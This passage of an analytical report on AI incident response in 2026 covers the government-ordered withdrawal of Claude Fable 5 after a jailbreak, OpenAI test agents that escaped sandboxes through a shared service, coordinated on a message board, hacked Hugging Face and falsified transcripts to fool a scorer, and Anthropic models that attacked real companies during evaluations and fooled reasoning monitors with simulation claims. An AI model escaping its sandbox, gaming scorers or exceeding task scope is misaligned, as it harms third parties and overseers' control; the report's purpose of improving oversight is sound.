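| What staff improvised | Tests from a hotel room, extra rounds of review, a later release date | Relatively little, since work on the safeguards had begun early | The 24-hour check and the restricted release |

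The times are only roughly comparable. The three months before Opus 4 began with a forecast and gave staff time to build safeguards, while the ten days before Claude 3.7 Sonnet began with a result that needed explaining. For Mythos Preview, the public record has no date for the decision to restrict access, so the six weeks run from the start of internal use to the announcement.

The policy was most useful for Opus 4, because it specified how to handle Anthropic's doubts and the company was able to follow it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the policy covered the right question, but the test scores fell between the results Anthropic had planned for. The policy did not address hacking, the main danger from Mythos Preview, so a drill based on its list of thresholds would have left out hacking too.

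## Withdrawing a model after release: Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Withdrawing a model that people already use is harder than keeping an unreleased one from the public, which was fairly simple with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) described how a developer might withdraw a released model almost three years before the US government made Anthropic withdraw two in one evening. Much of its approach comes from the way companies respond to cyberattacks.

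### Ways to restrict a released model

A deployment correction is a restriction that a developer places on a model after releasing it. O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds:

- restricting users, by banning particular people or by keeping access only for an approved list;
- limiting how much people can use the model, for example with a cap on requests per hour;
- removing or weakening functions, for example by filtering the model's answers or shortening the text it can take in at once;
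- restricting uses, for example by forbidding high-stakes applications or stopping the model from browsing the web;
- shutting the model down, which can mean anything from taking it off the market to destroying it.

A developer can combine these measures. Banning a few accounts might be enough if the danger comes from one group of criminals. If it could come from anyone, the developer might cut off the public but keep serving hospitals and power companies, where a sudden loss of service could itself be dangerous. Shutdown usually harms customers the most.

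O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into four stages. During preparation, the developer decides what would trigger a restriction, who may order it and what essential customers would use instead. During monitoring, staff and automated systems look for problems and pass real cases to the people who decide. During execution, the developer contains the damage, fixes the cause, alerts the authorities and moves customers to their substitutes. During recovery, it tests the repaired model, ideally with outside help, and reviews what went wrong.

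Much of O'Brien and colleagues' advice concerns preparation. Staff should train with the response plan on emergencies that are likely or would be very harmful, and on problems nobody has identified yet. Someone must be able to take over when a senior decision-maker is unavailable. Contracts should let the developer withdraw a model and include exceptions to any guarantee of uninterrupted service, so that the company doesn't feel pressed to restore a dangerous model early. O'Brien and colleagues don't say how a developer should divide the authority to act, but they mention Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop work.

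In one of their invented emergencies, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning. An automatic limit cuts off all but essential users. By five o'clock the security team has found that somebody or something is tampering with the requests, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without waking them. She can do this only because the company gave her the authority beforehand. OpenAI's rules of August 2026 come close to granting this authority for models under test, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published a rule that grants it for a model already on sale.

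### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

These measures work only while every request goes through the developer's service, where the company can refuse it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model on their own computers, retrain it to remove the safeguards and give copies to others, even if the developer deletes the original.

Cloud companies could help a little. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale use of AI takes place in big data centres, whose owners could find out who was running a dangerous open model and shut it down. Cloud companies could not shut down a copy on private hardware.

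### The launch of Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its partners in Project Glasswing. The two are the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so that defenders could use its hacking skills, while Fable 5 had filters covering hacking, biology and chemistry. If a filter caught a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that this happened in under 5% of sessions.

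Anthropic warned at launch that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible. It hoped to make them slow and expensive to find, and began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect them. Participants in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one. The UK AI Security Institute had got further. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) quotes Xander Davies, a researcher there, as saying his team needed only a few hours to make Fable 5 answer single malicious questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious task.

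The US government knew the model was coming. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to let federal agencies examine powerful models for up to 30 days before release. The scheme was voluntary and did not require government approval for a release. A source close to Anthropic told the news site Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and heard no objection.

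### Amazon's warning and the government's order

The finding that led to the shutdown came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

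Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said that in a call at 1 p.m. Eastern, Anthropic was given 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, and no further details.

The two sides also disagree about how easy it was to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, officials say they were told he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic calls "absolutely false". A person close to the company said that officials first asked for him around noon and that he was on the phone within an hour and a quarter. Even by that account, the wait was nearly as long as the deadline that followed, though the person said Anthropic offered other senior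 leaders in the meantime.

The deadline passed without agreement. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States.

### Why every customer lost access

The order restricted access for certain users, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check anyone's nationality in real time. It could have blocked foreign internet addresses, but that would not have identified a French engineer working in Seattle. The order took effect immediately and violating it risked criminal penalties, so Anthropic shut down both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

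Anthropic could not withdraw the models alone, because other companies also served them. According to a notice from Amazon's cloud service, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), Anthropic had asked Amazon to revoke access "for all users in all regions". The log dates the notice to 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, about four hours after the letter arrived. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

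Anthropic therefore took a little over four and a half hours to shut the models down after the letter, or nine after the first ultimatum. That is quick for a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But no public account separates the time spent arguing with officials and lawyers from the time spent shutting the models down. If the technical work alone took four hours, that would be worrying if a model were helping someone attack a power grid. A live drill could measure how long the technical work takes, as long as Amazon, Google and Microsoft took part. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues recommended that developers and cloud companies share a plan setting out who decides what and when each must inform the other.

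### The cost to customers

Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about Microsoft's chatbot Tay, withdrawn after 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, withdrawn after three days. Customers could also go back to Opus 4.8. If Anthropic had received the order six months later, complying would probably have broken far more products.

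The loss mattered more to people using the models to find and repair security flaws. In a letter, more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. They wrote that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders without any real risk to justify it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, warned that such bans could slow repairs and push people towards less transparent workarounds.

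The British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, SiliconANGLE reported. French politicians urged Europeans to back their own AI companies. The affected users could not have protected themselves by reading Anthropic's safety policy, because the US government made the decision.

The order came within days of news that Anthropic had filed to go public. Some foreign staff also lost access to models they had helped build.

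### What the government feared

In his letter, Lutnick expressed concern that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, and the administration feared cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). One official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos.

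Officials also distrusted Anthropic's handling of the risk. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that "Dario refused". A person briefed on Amodei's conversations disputed this, according to *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of it would have happened if Anthropic had paused access or moved to fix the problem.

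Amazon's warning may have prompted a decision that some officials already wanted, in which case a brief pause on Friday afternoon might have changed little. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The Pentagon had also been in a separate dispute with Anthropic for months.

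### Whether the jailbreak was serious

Anthropic replied that Amazon's method had uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if the government applied the same standard to everyone, it "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. In July 2023, Amodei had discussed with senators ways to recall dangerous models.

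Anthropic published more evidence on June 30. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models such as GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

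The company said it sets its filters to block many probably harmless requests, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. By its account, Amazon's method got past the filters in this margin but did not reach the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. This makes sense, but it doesn't fully answer the government's worry. If Amazon had found a gap within days, officials could reasonably ask what a determined attacker would find in a month. The British institute's testers had also already got the model to take several malicious steps.

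The evidence favours Anthropic on the narrower question of what Amazon had found. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report, said Amazon had asked only the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Anthropic had given her the report, but several US officials also told the New York Times that it was misleading. The newspaper also reported that the Commerce Department's own testing had revealed no significant concerns.

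S&P Global (2026) reported that the department's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He said other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to. Without seeing the evaluation, outsiders cannot tell whether the government knew something that would justify its alarm.

Other experts questioned the government's method more than its motive. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies the main difficulty as the requirement for a "release" of technology. American rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but only if such a release occurs. Someone who asks the model a question never sees its weights or code.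 The government might argue that a rival could copy the model's abilities through distillation, but its own rules have generally not counted potential access as a release.

Josh Kamdjou, who runs the security company Sublime Security, thought the government shouldn't necessarily restrict Mythos yet, but expected that a model might one day do enough harm to warrant restrictions.

### How access returned

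Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday. On June 18 four members of the House asked Lutnick what would persuade him to restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had first asked for a voluntary pause (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

Mythos 5 came back first, after a second letter on June 26 exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could then restrict access by organisation without checking each person's nationality. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 18 days offline according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire,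 Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed that the model was also working on Amazon's cloud service on July 1.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. According to Anthropic, government researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. That makes it harder to see why the old ones had warranted a shutdown.

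Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and faster warnings about significant jailbreaks. It also began setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports day and night. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it started work on a scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do;
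- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack;
- how easily others can find it.

Amazon's method would presumably have scored low on the first, given Anthropic's tests. With an agreed scale, Anthropic and the officials might at least have argued about the same thing on June 12. Anthropic promises to start putting protections in place for the most severe cases as soon as it has confirmed their severity, but it doesn't say who confirms it or how long confirmation may take.

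### A decision from outside the company

In all three of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical emergencies, the company's staff decide what to do and then inform the authorities. The developers' published policies mostly work the same way. OpenAI's incident plan allows for a report from a regulator, but its public summary doesn't cover a government order to withdraw a model within hours. In June 2026 Anthropic knew about the finding before the government did and apparently judged it minor. An investor's chief executive then separately passed the warning to the Treasury, where Anthropic had no authority to decide the response.

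A rehearsal could have prepared the company for part of this. Severe jailbreaks of released models were one scenario in the Readiness clause that Anthropic had dropped in February. Even a simple tabletop exercise on that scenario might have led staff to ask which users Anthropic could cut off separately. An organiser could add a call from Washington setting a 90-minute deadline without offering evidence, and make the chief executive unreachable for the first hour. The players would have to decide whether someone else may pause the model while they find out more, and whether pausing would mean accepting a standard that the company thinks unreasonable.

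Other developers have reason to practise this too. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

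## Test agents that broke out: how OpenAI and Anthropic found out in July 2026

In July 2026, a month after the dispute over Fable 5, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI found out on July 20, nine days after the main intrusion began. Anthropic found out on July 24, roughly three months after the earliest of the three intrusions it identified that day. Both companies were slow to find out, even though they already had much of the evidence in their own records.

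### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI left out the filters its public products have. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet.

The sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software. Agents used it to leave notes for one another and found that they could also reach the internet through it. Between July 11 and 13, some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its servers and copied four private collections of source code, according to OpenAI's August 26 technical report.

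Most of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release. Persistence became a problem because some of the tasks probably had no solution. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

### Three warnings before the break-in

Agents had been using the shared service in this way since May, during training. The first note asking other agents for help dates from May 12, and by May 26 agents were reaching the internet. Around then, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed unauthorized internet access. OpenAI does not say which team it was or whether anyone on it told others.

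On June 27, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over the shared service, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious scanning inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run. They also saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. They advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.

OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. The responders may have felt reassured once they traced the activity to a hacking test, since such a test is supposed to produce hacking. But knowing the cause did not make the activity harmless, and the agents were already working outside the test's limits.

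The third warning was an outage late on July 4, when the agents' traffic overloaded the shared service. Staff restoring it the next day found that someone had taken administrator control. They took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, rebuilt the service and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The leaders in charge of the response did not understand why communication between the agents mattered. They also did not know about the message board, although the staff on call had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen it in May.

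OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7, after the staff had closed the hole and changed the credentials. Because the intruders were OpenAI's own test agents, restarting the tests brought them back, though the same response would have been reasonable for an ordinary intrusion. The agents were on the internet again by the early hours of July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online.

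OpenAI's technical report showed that some employees had known about the message board. Eight days earlier, in mid-August, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) had described the board as unknown to them. Because two groups had seen it, OpenAI needed a better way to get what they knew to the people deciding whether to restart, as well as better monitoring.

### How OpenAI made the connection

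Hugging Face detected the attack on its systems, stopped it and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents had caused the breach, and over the following days they continued to attack OpenAI's research systems.

On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, a security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research network. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for that security tool, and gained control of a group of research computers.

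The alert came just after 5 a.m. California time on a Sunday. The June 27 alert had come on a Saturday, and the July 5 alert on the Sunday of a holiday weekend. OpenAI doesn't attribute any of the delays to the timing, but a company that rehearses only on weekday afternoons would be practising under easier conditions than these.

Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI. On July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that this was how OpenAI discovered it was responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of an OpenAI system. If OpenAI had asked three days earlier whether anything in the attack pointed to its own computers,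 it might have found out then.

| Date | Who knew what | Who could act | Where the path broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team had seen the message board and forbidden internet access | Unclear; the team could at least have reported it | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know |
| June 27 | Staff on call had traced the scanning to ExploitGym and recognised the board | Staff on call could advise; OpenAI does not name who could order a stop | Responders identified the cause but let the run continue |
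| July 5–7 | Incident leaders knew about the administrator takeover | Responders could take the service offline; OpenAI does not name who approved the restart | The tests resumed without the two earlier findings |
| July 17 | OpenAI knew that Hugging Face had suffered an attack | Either company could have compared evidence | OpenAI was asking as a possible victim |
| July 19 | Responders saw unusual activity and later linked it to ExploitGym | Responders could stop the runs, and did | It took five and a half hours to start stopping them |
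| July 20 | Both companies learned that they were investigating the same attack | Both | The path worked |

Stopping every copy of the models also took time. By July 23 staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, but on July 29 they found another version still running. A live drill could ask staff to find and stop every running copy of one model, then check whether they had missed any.

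### What METR found

OpenAI brought in outside investigators within days of its disclosure. Two people from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based mainly on more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

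According to METR, roughly 1,200 agents used the board between July 8 and 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents divided up the work, and one agent sent around a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, but took part because they thought it would help the group.

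In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) concluded that the agents broke in to obtain solutions to the test. METR later found that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the automated scorer worked. The agents could already produce the required answers by cheating, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

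The difference affects what a developer should fix. A company worried about theft might hide the answers better, but the agents METR studied would still have had an incentive to fool the scorer, especially when a task was impossible and they had no acceptable way to give up. In a drill, the organisers could suggest a plausible motive for the agent's behaviour on the first day and contradict it on the third, to see whether anyone revises the plan.

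METR also found that agents had falsified small passages in about 7% of the transcripts. The agents were obviously testing a way to fool the scorer, and METR saw no sign that they meant to deceive people. Still, investigators would rely on the same records, so a response plan should include a second source, such as network logs.

### How far METR could look

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about the agents and to the period from June 26 to July 13, and excluded its own detection and response. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes only from OpenAI, and no independent party has confirmed who knew what in May, on June 27 or on July 5.

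METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free credits to analyse the transcripts with OpenAI's models. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR wrote that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed, apart from the removals it noted. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators had influenced its judgement during drafting and editing.

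METR accepts that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the forum version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, thought OpenAI's terms were much too restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access and editorial independence as US transport accident investigators, and suggested that the law might require this after serious incidents.

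That seems a fair standard for judging whether a company handled an emergency well. METR had enough time in six days to correct the story about motive, which was valuable. But the most useful part of an after-action report is its account of the response, and an investigator can't write that without being able to examine the response.

### OpenAI's lessons

OpenAI was less defensive in its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), than in the technical report it published the same day. In the report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary, it wrote "should" instead of "could", and added that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

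Monitoring was another weakness. OpenAI already had automated systems that read models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these evaluations. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that keeping close watch on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI replied that it had closely monitored only its highest-risk work. Evaluations were not in that category, even though they combined strong hacking ability with reduced safeguards.

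The company is adding a procedure for misbehaving models to its incident response plan. It promises to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run, isolate systems, notify outsiders or approve a restart. Restart approval is easy to overlook. On July 5 responders stopped the damage quickly, and the more harmful decision was to start again two days later.

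### The 30-minute rule

In August, OpenAI announced a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the presumption that on-call staff seem to have made on June 27.

The rule moves part of the decision from a person's judgement to a default, but people still have to carry out the pause. OpenAI is building a system that would end an evaluation if nobody answered the page, and eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

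The monitoring behind the rule covers all evaluations and reinforcement learning in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, which OpenAI decided in August might have critical hacking abilities, it covers every use with tools. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI might face pressure to reduce this substantial running cost after a few months without an incident.

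On July 19, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before agents read the stored secrets. But the responders didn't connect the alert to ExploitGym until later, so they didn't yet know which run to pause. OpenAI is developing tools to find and halt evaluations by type, which should help.

The June 27 alert is a harder test of the new rule. The alarm was genuine, so under the rule staff should have stopped the run. But they had found an explanation within the company, and a tired responder might dismiss the alert as normal behaviour for a hacking test and record a false alarm. Anthropic had a similar problem in training. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), reviewers sometimes dismissed warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, and the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI could replay the June 27 alert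 to staff who don't recognise it and count how many would let the run continue.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI developed the system knowing what had happened, and a new kind of misbehaviour might be harder to catch. An early alert is also not enough by itself, since OpenAI had one on June 27, two weeks before the breach.

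### Anthropic searches its old tests

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check whether any of its own models had reached the internet during a hacking test. It started on July 23, and stopped all its hacking evaluations the same day after finding transcripts in which a model might have done so. By the next day it had found three cases among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them:

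- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the test's fictional target, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them, which belonged to a security company, to get further into that company's systems.
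- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised that the target was real.

On Monday, July 27, Anthropic notified the affected organisations. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. After months without notice, three more days may not have added much harm, but the organisations spent another weekend not knowing that someone had taken their data or credentials. Companies that rehearse their response could draft the first message to a victim in advance, since most cases would need much the same one.

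### The misunderstanding with Irregular

All three tests came from Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run hacking evaluations for Anthropic. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about the fault, but it doesn't explain what each had expected the other to do.

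The instructions made things worse because they described the environment but didn't list the systems the models were forbidden to touch. A model that found a real company could therefore mistake it for part of the exercise. Anthropic says that checking the connection beforehand, or watching the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic had been strengthening its security since April and had moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. It mainly monitored its own systems and its employees' use of agents. For most evaluations, it checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The gap in monitoring was largest for tests run by outside companies, where each side could easily assume the other was watching.

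### The fourth incident

Anthropic's July search was incomplete because the AI agents it used to decide which transcripts to examine missed a set in which the models also had internet access. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR. The set contained a fourth intrusion, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

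In September Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than a model failure, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it decided it had trusted those statements too much. It now says the models have two faults, biased reasoning that favours whatever lets them continue and a reckless willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

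Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. When researchers reran parts of its test with clearer signs that the internet was real, it usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The research model may have stopped by luck, because it continued the attack in most reruns.

This weakens one of the new safeguards. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Monitors that block actions during a test reliably caught this kind of behaviour. OpenAI's 30-minute rule also relies partly on systems that read models' reasoning, so a model that gives a convincing excuse might never trigger the alarm.

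METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. Anthropic gave it wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information. In October, Anthropic also gave METR's researchers the same kind of access to its internal systems that employees have (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). These terms should let METR look well beyond the records the company selects, which was harder during its six days at OpenAI.

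### Halting and resuming outside tests

Anthropic stopped outside companies from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own as well. By August 31 both had resumed. Any organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced hacking safeguards must now commit to certain practices:

- The test environment has no internet access by default, and the tester checks this before every evaluation.
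- The model first tries to escape from the environment, under close human supervision.
- The tester confirms that each task has a solution.
- The instructions state what the model may and may not do.
- A monitor watches the model's reasoning and actions, and if the model goes beyond the permitted scope, it alerts a person and ends the test.

Anthropic follows the same practices itself. Its new filter blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a person. This automates the decision more fully than OpenAI's 30-minute limit does. The decision is also easier to automate, because ending one test is much less disruptive than pausing a large training run.

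The first condition would have prevented the four incidents, but it doesn't fit every test. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in a test that deliberately gave it internet access. For such tests, Anthropic says it will work with the outside tester to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes too far.

### Would a tabletop exercise have helped?

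| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Time from intrusion to discovery | Nine days for Hugging Face | Roughly three months for the earliest case found in July; about seven months for the January case |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic |
| What led to the discovery | A security alert, then a call about stolen credentials | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Time to start stopping the tests | Five and a half hours from the July 19 alert, but 22 days from the June 27 alert | The same day that staff found suspicious transcripts |
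| Time to tell the victims | The same day | Three days |

OpenAI found out sooner largely because its agents attacked a company that was able to notice. Anthropic's models did less damage, and apparently no victim complained, so the evidence could have stayed in the archive indefinitely. Once Anthropic searched, it found the first three cases in two days, and it could have run the same search in the spring.

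A tabletop exercise would probably have exposed OpenAI's fault, but only if the organisers had given each group different information. Usually everyone sits in one room and hears the same injects, so the leaders learn everything without anyone having to pass it on. The organisers would have had to tell a research team about the May sighting, the staff on call about the June alert and the incident leaders about the July outage, then see whether the leaders asked the others anything before restarting the tests. The exercise would not have found the unknown software flaws that the agents used, but OpenAI could have kept the tests switched off without knowing about them.

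The same exercise would have been less useful at Anthropic. If someone had asked whether the tests had internet access, staff from both companies would presumably have said no, and the discussion would have moved on. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the test environment would have shown whether they did in about a minute. A good organiser could still have asked how anyone would know if the answer were wrong, and the players might have realised that nobody was watching most of the tests as they ran.

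Anthropic's new conditions require the technical check, but they don't cover how Anthropic and Irregular should coordinate after an alarm. If a monitor ends a test at Irregular on a Saturday night, someone there has to know whom to call at Anthropic, and the person they call needs the authority to stop the same test everywhere else.

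## Deciding that a threshold is crossed and whether to stop training, August to November 2026

The July break-ins led OpenAI and Anthropic to stop some of their hacking tests. Over the next four months, both companies also had to decide whether their models had become dangerous enough to stop or slow training. In August OpenAI concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the upper threshold in its Preparedness Framework. In November Anthropic declared that it had crossed its own threshold for automating AI research. Both companies paused or delayed some training, mostly without being required to by their written rules.

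### OpenAI's pause after the break-in

OpenAI imposed its first restrictions before anyone had rated Astra. Immediately after the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each kind of work separately before letting it resume. It later deactivated the unreleased research model behind most of the break-in, according to Fortune (2026).

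OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. Its announcements don't give exact dates, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on July 30, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the breach forced the company to pause training. The two-week pause therefore probably began before August 6, when OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra, in which case the rule for Critical models did not cause it.

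If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, the framework also requires it to check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. After the July break-in, this required a review but not a pause in training. OpenAI's leaders seem to have chosen the pause themselves.

### An overnight conclusion about Astra

In early August, a few days of internal tests showed large gains in Astra's coding and hacking abilities. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached a Critical level in cybersecurity. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. OpenAI announced the finding the next day, and a White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay the release (*OpenAI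 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The news spread quickly, but it is unclear who made the decision. OpenAI writes only that "we" reached the conclusion. Its announcement mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which normally judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, nor the framework's fast track, which seems well suited to an overnight decision.

### Did OpenAI have to halt?

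The framework requires OpenAI to halt development when a model has reached Critical, and on August 7 OpenAI had concluded only that Astra might have reached it. Unlike Anthropic's version 2.2, the framework has no rule that doubtful cases count as crossing the threshold, though it requires extra safeguards for a model that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical. OpenAI therefore had to strengthen its safeguards but could argue that it did not yet have to halt.

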